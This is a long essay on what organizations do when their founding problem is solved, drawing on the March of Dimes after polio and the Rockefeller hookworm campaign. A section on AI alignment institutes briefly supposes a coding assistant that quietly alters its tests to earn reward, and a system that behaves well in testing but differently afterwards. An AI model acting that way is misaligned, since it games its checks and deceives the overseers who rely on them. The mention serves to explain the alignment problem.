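# Mission Obsolescence: What an Organization Should Do When Its Problem Is Solved or Transformed

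## What it means for an organization's problem to go away

Mission obsolescence occurs when the problem an organization was founded to address no longer requires the work it was set up to do. It can happen to a research institute, a campaign for a new law, or a charity that fights a disease. Clear cases are uncommon because few organizations fully achieve their goals, and the sociologists who have written about the subject rely on a few examples. An organization with an obsolete mission usually still has money, staff and public goodwill, and its board has to decide what to do with them.

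The standard example is polio. President Franklin Roosevelt created the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis (an older name for the disease) in January 1938. His former law partner, Basil O'Connor, built it into a national organization with 3,100 county chapters and a headquarters, funded by small gifts from tens of millions of Americans. The foundation paid for Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine and helped direct the nationwide field trial of 1954. The vaccine was declared safe and effective on April 12, 1955. The foundation had taken in more than $64 million the year before. According to Baghdady and Maddock (2008), in *Marching to a Different Mission*, no voluntary health organization had ever before conquered the disease it was founded to fight.

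### Purpose, problem and programme

In the common claim that the foundation's mission ended that day, "mission" covers three things, each of which the vaccine affected differently. The purpose is what the charter commits an organization to. The problem is the condition in the world that the founders wanted to change. The programme is the daily work of staff and volunteers.

All three appear in Roosevelt's announcement of the foundation, in the National Archives' *Transcript of Statement on the New National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis* (1937). The purpose was to "lead, direct, and unify the fight on every phase of this sickness." The problem was both the epidemics that kept returning to American cities and the hundreds of thousands of people whom earlier epidemics had disabled. The programme included money for research into causes and prevention, training for doctors in early diagnosis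 and up-to-date treatment, and help for paralyzed people to earn a living in their own communities.

The vaccine would stop the epidemics once enough people had received it, but it did nothing for anyone already paralyzed. The search for a first vaccine was over, though the foundation's knowledge of viruses was as useful as before. The foundation's purpose still covered "every phase of this sickness", including rehabilitation, so a board that read it literally could have found decades of work in it. A donor who had given money to stop the epidemics could just as reasonably think the job was done, and contributions started to fall almost at once.

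In many arguments about obsolescence, one person is talking about the organization's purpose and another about its programme. The problem is a better guide to whether an organization should continue than a broadly worded purpose, because such a purpose will outlast almost any problem.

### Solved, moot and redefined

A problem is solved when someone has dealt with it to a standard that informed outsiders accept. The Sons of Liberty and the Committees of Correspondence, two associations that opposed British rule in colonial America, dissolved once the Revolution and the Continental Congress had achieved their aims. The encyclopedia article *Voluntary Associations* mentions them among cases that still need proper historical study, so they are more useful as an illustration of the definition than as evidence for a theory.

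A problem is moot for an organization when the organization's approach has not solved it, but further work no longer changes the outcome. The Townsend movement formed in the United States during the Depression to promote a plan to restore prosperity through monthly government payments to the aged. Then the Depression ended and private pension plans appeared. More campaigning could not bring about a recovery that had already happened. The organization kept itself going by offering recreation for the elderly and selling goods, but its membership fell sharply. An organization can easily miss that its problem is moot, because the problem may still be visible and doing harm.

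A problem is redefined when its name stays the same but its content changes, so that the old work no longer addresses it. The founders of the Young Men's Christian Association wanted to improve the spiritual, mental and social condition of young men, and evangelism was central to their work. As society became more secular and new ideas about personality and character spread, that goal came to mean different work. The YMCA moved toward social and athletic activities and admitted boys, women and non-Protestants.

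Two other conditions look similar but call for different treatment. One is a failed approach, where the method did not work and the problem remains. If the 1954 trial had shown that Salk's vaccine did not work, polio would have returned the next summer, and the foundation would have had good reason to try another vaccine. The other is mission drift, where the problem remains but the organization moves away from working on it. The sociologist Philip Selznick described something like this in a 1949 book on the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency for developing the Tennessee River basin. The agency delegated parts of its farm programme to local organizations, which gained a place in its policymaking. The valley's needs remained, but Selznick concluded that this arrangement had deflected the agency from some of its major goals.

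The boundaries can be hard to draw. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union campaigned for abstinence from alcohol, especially among the poor, and drew its members from the middle class and above. Then the middle class became more relaxed about drinking. Loyal members saw a failed approach and a cause more urgent than ever, since people were drinking, while much of the public no longer saw a problem of the kind the Union described. The Union began expressing moral indignation at the new middle class, and its membership shifted down the social scale without changing in size. Which label fits depends on whose view of the problem counts, so the definition of "solved" refers to informed outsiders.

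### Goal succession and goal displacement

Sociologists have two names for what organizations do with their goals at such moments. The more hopeful one, the succession of goals, comes from Peter Blau, who studied two government agencies in the 1950s. He observed that when the agencies reached their goals, or events made those goals irrelevant, they shifted toward new ones and did not necessarily behave in a rigid, bureaucratic way. Blau wrote that "the attainment of organizational objectives generates a strain toward finding new objectives." In his account, an organization needs new goals to give its members incentives and to justify its existence. David Sills applied the idea to the polio foundation in a 1957 book. He predicted that the foundation would adjust well to success, largely because its volunteers had already made it broader than a single-purpose organization. The term "goal succession"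 is most useful in a slightly narrower sense than Blau's, meaning the deliberate adoption of a new goal after the old one is reached or becomes irrelevant.

Goal displacement is the process by which an organization's survival replaces the goal it was set up to serve. The idea goes back to Robert Michels, who in 1911 published a study of political parties based largely on the German Social Democrats, a party he had belonged to. The encyclopedia article *Michels, Robert* describes a shift from an ultimate goal, such as a socialist society, to the instrumental goal of perpetuating the party. This happens partly because officials depend on the party for their living. An official who has left the factory floor would face financial disaster on losing the post. Michels observed in *Oligarchy* that an official who has held a post for long enough comes to regard it as personal property.

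Displacement can also happen without such self-interest. Merton (1957), in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, traced it to rules. A large organization needs reliable behaviour, so it trains its people to feel strongly about following procedure. They become attached to the procedure rather than its aim, and keep following the rule in situations it was never meant for. Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. American officials refused Balchen citizenship because the expedition had interrupted his five years of continuous residence, although it was an American expedition that had sailed under the American flag. Merton also thought it too easy to attribute resistance to change to vested interests alone. Officials take pride in their craft and resist changes to it that others impose, which seems at least as likely among scientists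 as among clerks.

Succession and displacement can look identical from the outside, since either may leave an organization busy with a new goal. Scholars have classed the polio foundation as an example of both. Sills saw its change of cause as a successful adjustment. Tolbert and Hiatt, in *On Organizations and Oligarchies*, cite Sills's study as work in Michels's tradition and point out that birth defects, the foundation's next cause, were a much broader goal and presumably harder to reach. They suspect that such changes mostly serve leaders' interest in perpetuating the organization, though they add that the studies themselves rarely say so openly.

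A better test of whether a new goal is real than asking about motives is how the board acts when the goal conflicts with the organization's survival. Motives will not settle the question, because Blau included the need to justify one's existence in his account of succession, and Michels thought that leaders often identify the organization's interests with their own without noticing. A board that is committed to the new goal will give up a programme that somebody else can run better, and will be able to say what result would count as finishing. If survival has taken over, the board will keep whatever brings in money and members, and will describe the goal so loosely that nothing could complete it.

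By that test the polio foundation's record is mixed. In 1958 O'Connor announced that it would become a "flexible force" against health problems in general, a goal it could never complete. In 1964 the foundation gave up its arthritis work to a newly reconstituted Arthritis Foundation. The handover counts only modestly in its favour, because work on birth defects still gave it a reason to exist.

### What a board can do

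If a board concludes that its organization's problem has gone away, it has five main choices, which it can combine. The polio foundation's leaders considered or tried nearly all of them.

- Close. The board winds up the organization and disposes of what is left. O'Connor and his colleagues asked themselves in the early 1950s whether they would have to do this, and decided against it.
- Hand over. The board transfers work, staff, data or money to a body that will continue it, as the foundation did with arthritis.
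- Merge. The organization joins another one in a neighbouring field. The national officers of the Arthritis and Rheumatism Foundation agreed to a merger with the polio foundation in the 1950s, and their own chapters voted it down.
- Take up a new problem. This is goal succession, and it is the choice for which the polio foundation, now the March of Dimes, is famous.
- Shrink to the remaining duties. These are obligations that outlive the main task, such as care of patients, watching for a return of the problem, and keeping records.

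Boards tend to underestimate the obligations that remain after a problem is solved. The polio foundation had promised to help pay for patients' care, and the vaccine did not cure people who already had the disease. By 1959 its chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million, just as donors were losing interest. O'Connor ended the aid programme in 1960 and spent several years paying off the debt. An organization that plans to close needs to set money aside for these obligations while it is still receiving donations.

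### Three positions

There are three broad views on what an organization should do. The first is that founders should set a closing date or spending limit before the work begins and keep to it whatever the state of the problem. The main example is the Rockefeller campaign against hookworm in the American South. The second is that an organization with rare abilities should apply them to a new problem, and the March of Dimes is the strongest example. The third is that large problems usually change form rather than end, so the people who understood the old form should continue with the new one.

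Their supporters disagree about facts as much as values, especially on three points. One is whether the problem is over. People who think victories are usually partial will see an early closing date as desertion, while those who have watched organizations find ever more marginal work on a solved problem will see it as a safeguard.

Another question is whether the organization's abilities transfer to a new problem. A laboratory that knows viruses can study other viruses, but a fundraising network built on fear of one disease may not work for a less frightening one. The American Red Cross came out of the world wars with a structure and budget too large for disaster relief alone, and it added public health work and a blood donor programme. *Voluntary Associations* classes this as a successful adaptation because the Red Cross grew in size and influence and raised more money in peacetime. But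 the Red Cross could have grown in these ways even if another body would have run the blood programme better.

The last question is whether insiders can judge when the problem has gone away. The people who know most about a problem usually depend on its continuing for their salaries and self-respect. A fixed end takes the decision away from them in advance. Under the other two positions, the organization has to trust them or find an outside check.

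### AI alignment and the alignment institute

These questions take an unusual form for organizations working on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems, including ones more capable than people, to pursue what their designers and users intend.

The problem comes from how developers build such systems. They train a modern AI model instead of writing out its behaviour as a list of instructions. They start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, have it produce outputs, score them, and use an automatic procedure to shift the numbers toward whatever scored better. After many repetitions, the system does well on the score. This goes wrong when the score doesn't match what the developers intended. Suppose a company trains a programming assistant by rewarding it whenever its code passes a set of tests. The assistant can earn the same reward by writing correct code or by quietly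 altering the tests.

An engineer who reads the code can catch that. The problem is harder when a system's work is too long or difficult for people to check, or when a system behaves well during a test and differently afterwards.

An alignment institute is a nonprofit research body, independent of the AI companies, founded to work on this problem. Its charter might commit it to seeing that advanced AI benefits humanity, a purpose about as broad as "every phase of this sickness." Its research programme is likely to be much narrower, such as developing a mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason or methods for interpreting what goes on inside a trained network.

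Such an institute could face all three kinds of obsolescence. The problem would be solved if researchers anywhere found methods that informed outsiders accepted as sufficient. It would be moot for the institute if the AI companies' own staff, or AI systems working for them, did the research so much faster that nothing the institute published made a difference. It would be redefined if "alignment" came to mean managing the conduct of AI products already in use, while the institute went on studying hypothetical machines. The institute's board would also lack the clear measure of progress that O'Connor had. Health officers could count polio cases each summer and watch the number fall, but a dangerous AI system may give no sign that it is dangerous until someone relies on it.

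## The case for a fixed end: the Rockefeller hookworm campaign

Before a board can close its organization because it has succeeded, it has to decide that it has succeeded. Founders can spare the board that decision by setting a fixed end, either by date or by budget. The oil magnate John D. Rockefeller did so in 1909, when he set up the Rockefeller Sanitary Commission for the Eradication of Hookworm Disease with $1 million to last five years. It closed on schedule in December 1914. Hookworm was still common in the American South at the time, although people often remember the campaign as having eliminated it there, as in the title of Philanthropy Roundtable's *Eliminating Hookworm in the U.S.* Much of the argument about fixed ends depends on whether closing while the disease was still common counts as a failure.

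### The argument for stopping on a date

Frederick Gates, a former Baptist minister who advised Rockefeller on his giving, wanted philanthropy to be "wholesale" rather than "retail". Retail giving helps people in need for a while without addressing the cause of their trouble. Wholesale giving sets up a system that keeps helping people after the donor's money runs out. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, hookworm attracted Gates because it offered a way to start public health systems in the southern states, only four of which had a health board with a budget or any real legal power.

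Wickliffe Rose, a Tennessee philosophy professor who ran the commission, turned this into a method in which outsiders would show what worked and governments would then pay for it. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1915* states the idea most fully. The Archive Center credits the passage to Rose, but it comes from the report signed by Jerome Greene, the foundation's secretary. The error matters little, because Greene added that Rose's own report stressed the same policies.

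Greene argues that even the largest private fortune is tiny beside what a society has to spend on its own health. A rich charity could help many people in one community by spending lavishly, but no other community could afford to copy the work. The charity should therefore clean up a small area at a price an ordinary county could pay. This "object lesson" could then spread on public money long after the charity had left. If Greene is right, a charity that is still paying for the work decades later has not succeeded, because the governments it meant to persuade have not taken over.

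Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune running Sears, Roebuck and sat on the Rockefeller Foundation's board, opposed permanent foundations. His grandson Peter Ascoli tells the story in Philanthropy Roundtable's *Julius Rosenwald’s Crusade*. In April 1928 Rosenwald told the trustees of his own foundation, the Rosenwald Fund, that they must spend everything, including the principal, within 25 years of his death. He explained why in the *Saturday Evening Post* in January 1929 and the *Atlantic Monthly* that May. In his experience, trustees of large funds wanted to conserve the principal and even add to it. He also thought that organizations that go on indefinitely almost always become bureaucratic and that their staff do the work perfunctorily.

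He also thought that donors could not foresee what later generations would need, and he collected examples. Bryan Mullanphy had left money to help travellers stranded in St. Louis on their way west by covered wagon. Then the railroad came, and the money sat in a vault because nobody could legally spend it on anything else. Benjamin Franklin had left funds in Boston and Philadelphia for young craftsmen who had served an apprenticeship, a class that had since disappeared.

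Rosenwald wanted trustees to spend capital carefully. In the *Atlantic* he suggested letting them spend perhaps 5 or 10 percent of it in any one year, on top of the income, if they found a good use for the money.

Gates, Rose and Rosenwald relied on three claims between them: people do better work when they know their time is limited, help that will end gives others a reason to take responsibility, and people alive in fifty years will understand the problems of their time better than any founder can now. The hookworm campaign gives some evidence on the first two, but the third needs to be tested with other cases.

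### How the campaign worked

Hookworm larvae live in warm, damp soil and burrow through bare skin, usually between the toes. They travel through the blood and lungs to the gut, where they attach themselves and feed on blood. A person with several hundred worms becomes severely anaemic and exhausted, and an infected child may not grow properly. The worms' eggs leave the body in faeces. Where people have no privy, the eggs hatch in the soil and the cycle starts again. In 1909 a dose or two of thymol and Epsom salts cured most patients, but a cured child who kept walking barefoot over the same ground could catch the disease again. Prevention meant building privies and changing habits across a poor and mostly rural region.

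Charles Stiles, a government zoologist who had identified the American species of hookworm, spent years trying to interest officials in it. According to Southern Exposure's *The Great Hookworm Crusade*, he explained the disease to the journalist Walter Page on a train in 1908. Page introduced him to Rockefeller's advisers, and they organized the commission on October 26, 1909.

From the start, the commission's leaders arranged for the states to own the work. The commission paid the field staff, but the campaign director in each state was a state official. The state's health authorities and the commission chose the director jointly, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *Rockefeller Sanitary Commission for the Eradication of Hookworm Disease records*. Rose took an office in Washington because southerners distrusted New York. He also advised the campaign director in Arkansas to leave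 Rockefeller's name off the office there. Nine states began work in 1910, and Kentucky and Texas joined in 1912.

Under the campaign's first plan, field staff diagnosed patients and sent them to private physicians for treatment, to avoid competing with local doctors. This did not work, because many of the doctors were uninterested or hostile, and the patients who most needed the medicine could least afford it. In December 1910 Marion County, Mississippi, tried a free dispensary instead. Its organizer, Dr. John Cully, recalled long afterwards that the county board had at first refused him $300 for it. The board paid after he collected stool samples from its members' sons, hatched the larvae, and set up a microscope in the courthouse so that the fathers could see them.

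Large crowds came to the dispensary, and Rose told the other state directors to open dispensaries everywhere. A dispensary usually stayed in a county for about six weeks, opening one day a week at each of several places. People brought a sample, watched a technician search it for eggs, listened to a lecture on privies, and went home with medicine. Staff treated 74,000 people in 66 counties in 1911 and about 150,000 people in 1912. The *Report on Work for the Relief and Control of Uncinariasis* (hookworm disease) describes two surveys that staff also carried out in each county. In one, they examined at least 200 rural children aged 6 to 18, chosen at random. In the other, they inspected at least 100 rural homes to see what kind of privy each had, if any.

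The commission required each county to pay the local costs of its dispensary. Rose told Mississippi's director that every southern county could afford to pay until the job was "thoroughly done" (Elman, Feltey and colleagues, 2024, *How the Struggle for Public Health in the Jim Crow South*). The rule fitted the theory, but it gave a veto to county officials who had won office by promising low taxes. Commissioners in Albemarle, North Carolina, withdrew their money because they thought the spending would ruin the party with voters. Tennessee's director asked the commission not to publicize the school privies that several counties had agreed to build, because the news would cause an outcry among taxpayers.

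State governments could be just as difficult. *The Hook Worm* (1911), an editorial in a Texas medical journal, explained that Texas had turned the offer down because it had no money to add to Rockefeller's. In Arkansas, the legislature passed a public health bill in 1911, but the official copy disappeared. The governor signed a printed copy instead, but the attorney general ruled it invalid because it differed from the original in a minor detail. Arkansas did not allow state-supported work until 1913, when the commission had about a year left.

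Late in the campaign, Rose's staff began what they called intensive community work. They chose small places, averaging 825 inhabitants, and tried to examine everyone, treat everyone who had worms, and get a decent privy built at every home. By June 1915 they had finished 28 communities. Of the 4,507 homes there, the number without a privy had fallen from 2,115 to 547, at a cost of about $1.02 per resident. In seven of the communities, every home had a privy.

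This was the purest example of the object lesson, and the sanitation work went well. But Rockefeller money paid for nearly all of it in those first communities. The staff had shown that a county could get privies built cheaply, but not yet that it would pay for them.

### What the commission counted

Published totals for the campaign differ, mostly because they cover different periods.

| What the total covers | Examined | Result |
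|---|---|---|
| The South to the end of 1914, from the commission's final report (Southern Exposure) | About 1.3 million people, in 596 of 1,142 counties | About 700,000 treated |
| The South to June 30, 1915 (*Report on Work for the Relief and Control of Uncinariasis*) | 1,381,863 people, with dispensary work complete in 693 counties | 726,184 treated |
| Work by the commission and its successor to the end of 1915 (Rockefeller Foundation) | 1,462,726 people | 534,215 found infected (36.5 percent) |

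The commission and its helpers treated 726,184 people, apparently far more than they found to be infected. The likely reason is that private doctors treated 254,571 of these people, many of whom the commission may never have examined by microscope. Its own field staff treated 471,613, fewer than the number found infected.

The common statement that 40 percent of southerners had hookworm is based on the county surveys of rural schoolchildren, who were probably the group most likely to go barefoot and catch it. The figure is a good estimate for those children but too high for the whole population.

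The commission also often counted people as cured because they had received medicine, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center, and staff rarely checked whether they had taken it. In the intensive communities, staff did re-examine some people, and they confirmed a cure in 993 of the 3,252 treated, or 30.5 percent. The true share must have been higher, because staff could not re-examine many of the others, but nobody knows how much higher.

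### Whether eradication was the goal

The commission had "eradication" in its name, but the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1913-14* (1915) denied that the programme had ever contemplated complete eradication under the commission's supervision. The aim was to demonstrate in each state first that the disease was present, and then how to treat and prevent it. The Archive Center accepts this, and says the leaders saw hookworm as a way into public health work in general and that the word "eradication" helped them get people's attention.

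Earlier evidence mostly supports the foundation's denial, which could look like an excuse because the foundation published it in July 1915, after eradication had plainly not happened. In his 1909 letter of gift, quoted by the Rockefeller Archive Center, Rockefeller promised "a co-operative movement" for the cure and prevention of the disease and set no target for ending it. Rose, in his remark about counties paying until the job was done, treated eradication as the counties' task. In *The Hookworm Campaign in Alamance County*, a field report from North Carolina, Washburn (1914) presented the work there as a demonstration to interest people in sanitation, and quoted the view that the best part of such a campaign was "the collateral good it does".

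Elman, McGuire and Wittman (2014), in *The Rockefeller Sanitary Commission and Hookworm in the American South*, list eradication as one of the project's three goals, along with estimating how common the disease was and treating it. Rose and Gates probably did want hookworm gone eventually, but they did not expect a five-year commission to do it.

The way the commission closed supports that reading. On August 12, 1914, Rockefeller wrote that the five years of the pledge were ending. Southerners now knew how common the disease was and how to treat and prevent it, so he considered the commission's chief purpose accomplished. Stiles, who knew more about the worm than anyone else involved, thought the southern work was unfinished. Gates thought it was time for the state health boards to take over the work entirely, and he prevailed. By one estimate, the campaign had missed as many as three million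 infected people.

On December 31, 1914, Alabama, Georgia, Kentucky, Tennessee and Texas all still had heavily infected counties that no dispensary had visited. In Kentucky the staff could work for only about six months of each year, because winter cut off the worst-affected counties.

Staff kept working after that date, though. The Rockefeller Foundation had created the International Health Commission in June 1913, eighteen months before the closing date, to take the hookworm campaign to other countries. Rose became its director and ran it from the same Washington offices. The new commission also took over the remaining work in the South and funded the dispensaries in the five states, which had finished everywhere except Kentucky by the end of June 1915. Southern Exposure reports that the foundation kept paying half of state and county health costs in the South until 1917, then cut its support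 quickly.

The date and the money determined when the commission would end, and at that point it largely handed over its work, partly to the states and partly to another Rockefeller body. This makes the campaign a weaker example of a fixed end than its reputation suggests. Rockefeller could let the commission close on schedule because he had just given $100 million to a foundation with no closing date. A charity with no wealthy affiliate to take over its work would have left those counties unvisited.

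### What the deadline achieved

It is hard to tell whether the time limit made people work better. Rose moved quickly, dropping a failing plan after about a year and getting a new one running in nine states by the end of 1911. But staff who are short of time also go where the work is easy. Elman, McGuire and Wittman found that the commission met strong resistance and lacked the time and money to cover every county. It changed its methods in response, and this affected which counties it reached. They judged that this selectivity reduced the project's potential to treat, eradicate and measure the disease.

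County funding for the campaign varied widely by state. According to Elman and colleagues, 99 percent of North Carolina's counties and 93 percent of Mississippi's had contributed money by the end of 1914. In Arkansas 43 of 75 had, and in five other states only about a quarter had. The counties that missed out tended to be the poorest or the most opposed to public health, which are the places an object lesson most needs to reach. Five more years might have brought many of them in. Arkansas offers some evidence for this, since it got a valid public health law in 1913, two years after its first attempt failed.

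There is better evidence that others slowly took responsibility. The eleven states spent $216,195 of their own money on health departments in 1910 and $392,364 in 1914. Southern legislatures' appropriations for public health grew more than fivefold in the decade to 1920. In the campaign itself, however, each treatment cost the commission $1.15 and the county 13 cents, so a county credited with paying for its dispensary covered only about a tenth of the cost.

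The largest change came later. The Archive Center reports that by 1939 more than 1,370 counties across the United States had full-time health directors, up from a handful at best thirty years earlier. The Surgeon General gave the Rockefeller Foundation much of the credit. By then the foundation had spent more than $2.7 million on rural health, well over twice the original gift, and it withdrew only after the federal government had started paying for rural health units in 1934. The US Public Health Service and the states had also helped to pay for county departments. This evidence seems to support Rose's theory, but governments took about 25 years from the first Rockefeller grant to take over, and an endowed foundation helped them for most of that time.

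Handing the work over to existing governments also meant accepting how they treated Black citizens. The southern states in these years denied most Black citizens the vote and spent little public money on them. Rose said that the dispensaries worked "without race distinction", and they did treat Black patients. But the commission hired no Black physicians, although qualified candidates were available and the Tuskegee Institute's John Kenney asked for one. Elman and colleagues argue that this helped keep Black administrators out of the state agencies that the campaign left behind.

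They compare the commission with health campaigns that Black southerners ran themselves, none of which had an end date. The Atlanta Neighborhood Union opened a clinic in 1915, and by 1930 thousands of people relied on its clinics for basic care. Tuskegee's Movable School, which began in 1906 as a wagon that toured farms to teach agriculture and hygiene, ran until 1944. These groups had far less money than Rockefeller, but they stayed because the people running them lived with the problem, and a fixed end date would have made little sense to them.

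### What happened to the disease

In 2007, the economist Hoyt Bleakley estimated the campaign's effects by comparing areas where many children had hookworm beforehand with areas where few did. He found that school enrolment, attendance and literacy rose more in the badly infected areas, and that children who grew up there after the campaign earned more as adults. People who were already adults at the time of the campaign, and had much less hookworm than children, showed no such gain.

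That comparison is sensible, but it assumes that nothing else helped the worst-affected areas catch up. David Roodman later reanalysed the question with more census data and found that the gap between the two kinds of area was closing over a long period, with no clear change of pace that matched the campaign's dates. The treatment surely helped individual children, but how much it changed the region is much less certain.

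Hookworm did become rare in the South over the following decades, as people got richer and acquired shoes, plumbing and better housing. Whether it has gone completely is still disputed. *The Hookworm Blues* (Sanders and Goraleski, 2017) drew attention to a survey of 24 households in rural Alabama, in which 34.5 percent of 55 stool samples tested positive. None of the people had travelled abroad. The finding was widely reported, but 55 samples from one small group are not enough to estimate a rate for Alabama, let alone the South.

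Larger surveys have not replicated that result. *Parasitic Infection Surveillance in Mississippi Delta Children* (Bradbury, Arguello and colleagues, 2020) tested 89 samples from children in Sharkey County, Mississippi, and found no hookworm. This is weak evidence too, because the clay soil there does not suit the worm and the Rockefeller surveys had found no more than 5 percent infected. A 2023 study by Catherine Poole and colleagues provides stronger evidence. It tested samples from 704 children in parts of rural Alabama with poor sanitation and found no hookworm, although some of the families lived in homes that discharged raw sewage. Small pockets may survive, but hookworm is probably close to gone from the region, a century after the commission closed and mainly for reasons other than its five years of work.

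### Fixed ends since then

The Rosenwald Fund is in some ways a cleaner test of a fixed end than the hookworm commission, because no permanent sister organization supported it. The Fund nearly failed for a reason unrelated to its deadline. It held all its assets in Sears stock, which fell from $190 a share in 1929 to $10 in June 1932, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Rosenwald Fund a Precursor of the Gates Foundation*. At one point Rosenwald suggested combining it with two other foundations. It survived and closed in 1948, sixteen years after Rosenwald's death and nine years before his deadline, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation.

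Rosenwald persuaded few others. George Eastman and some other rich donors loosened the terms of their gifts, and a modest number of foundations have since closed on purpose. Ascoli concludes that Rosenwald's crusade had little impact because most donors want their names to last.

The Rockefeller Foundation also fits poorly with Rosenwald's claim about later trustees. Its charter committed it to "the well-being of mankind throughout the world", so its trustees could move on to malaria and yellow fever when those looked more promising, and did. The Mullanphy money went to waste because its terms were too narrow. A permanent fund with a broad purpose avoids that problem, though its trustees may still become complacent.

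The largest foundation so far to set a fixed end is the Gates Foundation, the global health and development charity that Bill Gates (no relation to Frederick) and Melinda French Gates founded in 2000. Its first charter called for it to close several decades after their deaths. In May 2025 Bill Gates announced that it would instead spend about $200 billion over the next twenty years and close on December 31, 2045. He wrote that there were too many urgent problems for him to keep money that could help people now, which is close to what Rosenwald told his trustees.

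Rose's staff wanted the hookworm campaign to leave behind a demonstration, which would be useful even if only half finished. Gates's plan is different because his foundation has committed itself to ending some diseases outright, including polio. If the polio virus is still circulating in one country in 2045, it can spread again from there, and someone else will have to pay for continued vaccination.

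Scientists have begun to use fixed terms as well. Around 2020, Adam Marblestone, Samuel Rodriques and others proposed focused research organizations, nonprofits with a full-time team, tens of millions of dollars, and usually about five years to build one thing a field needs, such as a dataset or a research tool. They were meant for projects that make no money for a company and are too big for a university laboratory because they need engineers working together for years. When the term ends, the team is supposed to release what it has built, pass it to an existing institution, or turn part of it into a company or a longer-lived nonprofit.

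A fixed term suits this kind of work because the founders can say in advance what counts as finished. But a useful tool needs upkeep even after the term ends. The Lean Focused Research Organization started in 2023 with a five-year plan to develop Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. If it succeeds, more mathematicians will depend on Lean after the five years than before, and someone will have to keep maintaining it. The founders' plan therefore includes making Lean financially independent.

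### When the date comes too early

The main objection to a fixed end, which Stiles held in 1914, is that the date can arrive before the work is done. A. Lawrence Lowell, the president of Harvard, told Rosenwald in 1929 that he was not so sure future generations would be as generous as the present one. If Lowell was right, a donor who spends everything now and trusts others to continue the work risks leaving later needs unmet.

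A defender of fixed ends would answer that work on most large problems is never done, so an organization that waits until it has finished will never close. With a fixed closing date, its leaders have to find out early who else is willing to continue the work, while they still have time and money to respond if nobody is. Founders can always start a new organization for what remains, but they have to make a new case for it to people who are free to refuse.

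This is a good answer where a willing successor exists and unfinished work keeps some of its value. Both were largely true of hookworm. A child cured at a dispensary in 1912 had at least some healthier months at school even if the county never built a privy. Rose's new commission was already running when the old one closed, and it completed the dispensary rounds outside Kentucky in only six more months. Prevention took much longer. By 1915 inspectors had visited 250,000 rural homes across the South, and half of them still had no privy of any kind.

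## The case for taking up a new problem: the March of Dimes after polio

Rosenwald trusted later generations to build whatever organizations they needed, but Basil O'Connor, who had spent seventeen years building one, thought it would be close to criminal to take it apart while it still worked. After the Salk vaccine succeeded in 1955, he kept the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis (now the March of Dimes) going and gave it new diseases to fight. Its leaders spent years planning the change, but the plan went badly for most of the first decade. They kept their papers, so historians can compare the plan with what happened.

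### O'Connor's argument

O'Connor said it would be a "criminal disservice to the American people" to shut down an organization with the foundation's experience, talent, popularity, community ties and scientific know-how.

The case for taking up a new problem rests on three premises. The first is that the foundation's assets were rare. Its local volunteers raised money in small gifts, so it did not depend on a few rich donors. Its medical director, the virologist Thomas Rivers, had designed the research programme that led to the vaccine. The second premise is that these assets would work on a different disease. A mother who had gone door to door for polio could do it again for something else, and scientists who could grow the polio virus could study other viruses. The third is that closing would waste them. A board can give away buildings or money, but if it disbands a network of volunteers,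 somebody has to recruit them all again.

The foundation's accounts complicate the claim about research, because most of the volunteers' money had paid for the care of people with polio. *Defining preventable birth defects* (Dron, 2025), a history based on the March of Dimes archives, reports that the foundation raised more than $489 million between 1938 and 1958. It spent $316.2 million of this (about 65 percent) on patient care and $34.2 million (about 7 percent) on research. The research had produced the vaccine, but if the foundation became mainly a research charity for some other disease, it would be asking its volunteers to support something quite different.

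### Planning before the vaccine worked

Salk began developing his vaccine in 1951 with a grant from the foundation, and O'Connor expected him to succeed. Over lunch that year, O'Connor compared himself to a head of General Motors whose car was about to be declared obsolete, and he asked Melvin Glasser to be "in charge of worrying" about the foundation's future. Glasser was a child-welfare activist he knew from the American Red Cross, which O'Connor had run from 1944 to 1949 while also running the foundation. When Glasser joined the staff in 1953, Raymond Barrows, another Red Cross colleague, was already executive director.

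Glasser began by finding out what the public would support, using two sets of surveys that Baghdady and Maddock describe. In early 1954 Gallup asked a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people what they knew about the foundation, how much they might give to its non-polio programmes, and which other health problems they thought important. It also surveyed chapter leaders and volunteers across the country. Columbia University's Bureau of Applied Social Research interviewed 234 chapter leaders and 1,000 members of the public about why they supported the foundation and how loyal they were to it. David Sills wrote up the combined study.

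The researchers concluded that the foundation was the strongest voluntary health organization in the country. They thought it could expect continued support for its polio work and could probably expand into other diseases, provided it kept its middle-class volunteers and its local chapters under a national headquarters.

According to Dron, they also recommended appealing to donors by stressing help for children and presenting science as a source of hope. Glasser took this up in a memorandum to O'Connor in November 1954. He wrote that people often gave out of "fantasy hope", so any new programme had to promise that research could someday, even in the very distant future, eliminate or greatly reduce the problem. If there was even a slight promise of success, he added, fantasy hope would "take care of the rest."

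O'Connor treated the surveys as proof that he could go ahead, but they were weak evidence. People were saying what they might give to programmes that did not exist yet, while polio still frightened them every summer. The chapter leaders were among the foundation's most committed supporters. The forecast of continued support for polio work soon proved wrong, as contributions had begun to drop even before the vaccine trial results came out in April 1955.

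### Choosing the new diseases

Glasser used the survey results to write 28 criteria for judging proposals. He then compiled statistics on diseases and disabling conditions, especially those that other national agencies were neglecting, and found 16 areas that urgently needed attention, including birth defects, alcoholism and juvenile delinquency. The foundation also considered muscular dystrophy, dental health and the common cold. Several health agencies invited the foundation to take over running them.

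Glasser then had to slow this work for 18 months while he helped direct the vaccine trial. When he came back to it in late 1955, he had a short list of geriatrics, mental health, arthritis and birth defects. He wrote a detailed proposal for each, and the foundation's leaders and outside experts reviewed them. In November 1956 O'Connor, Barrows, Glasser and Rivers met in the Bahamas to decide.

Glasser had identified old age as a huge public health concern, but it met few of his criteria. It did not follow naturally from the polio work or suit volunteers who thought of themselves as a citizen army fighting a disease. Rivers feared the public would associate the foundation only with the old. O'Connor thought people saw care of the elderly as welfare, that the chapters would not be interested, and that there was no clear path for research.

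Mental illness was widespread but poorly defined, and little of the research the foundation had sponsored applied to it. The leaders expected the shame around psychiatric problems to make fundraising hard. They also had trouble thinking of useful work for volunteers, because so little was known about promoting mental health. And they wondered whether the staff would be satisfied working with patients who took years to recover, if they recovered at all.

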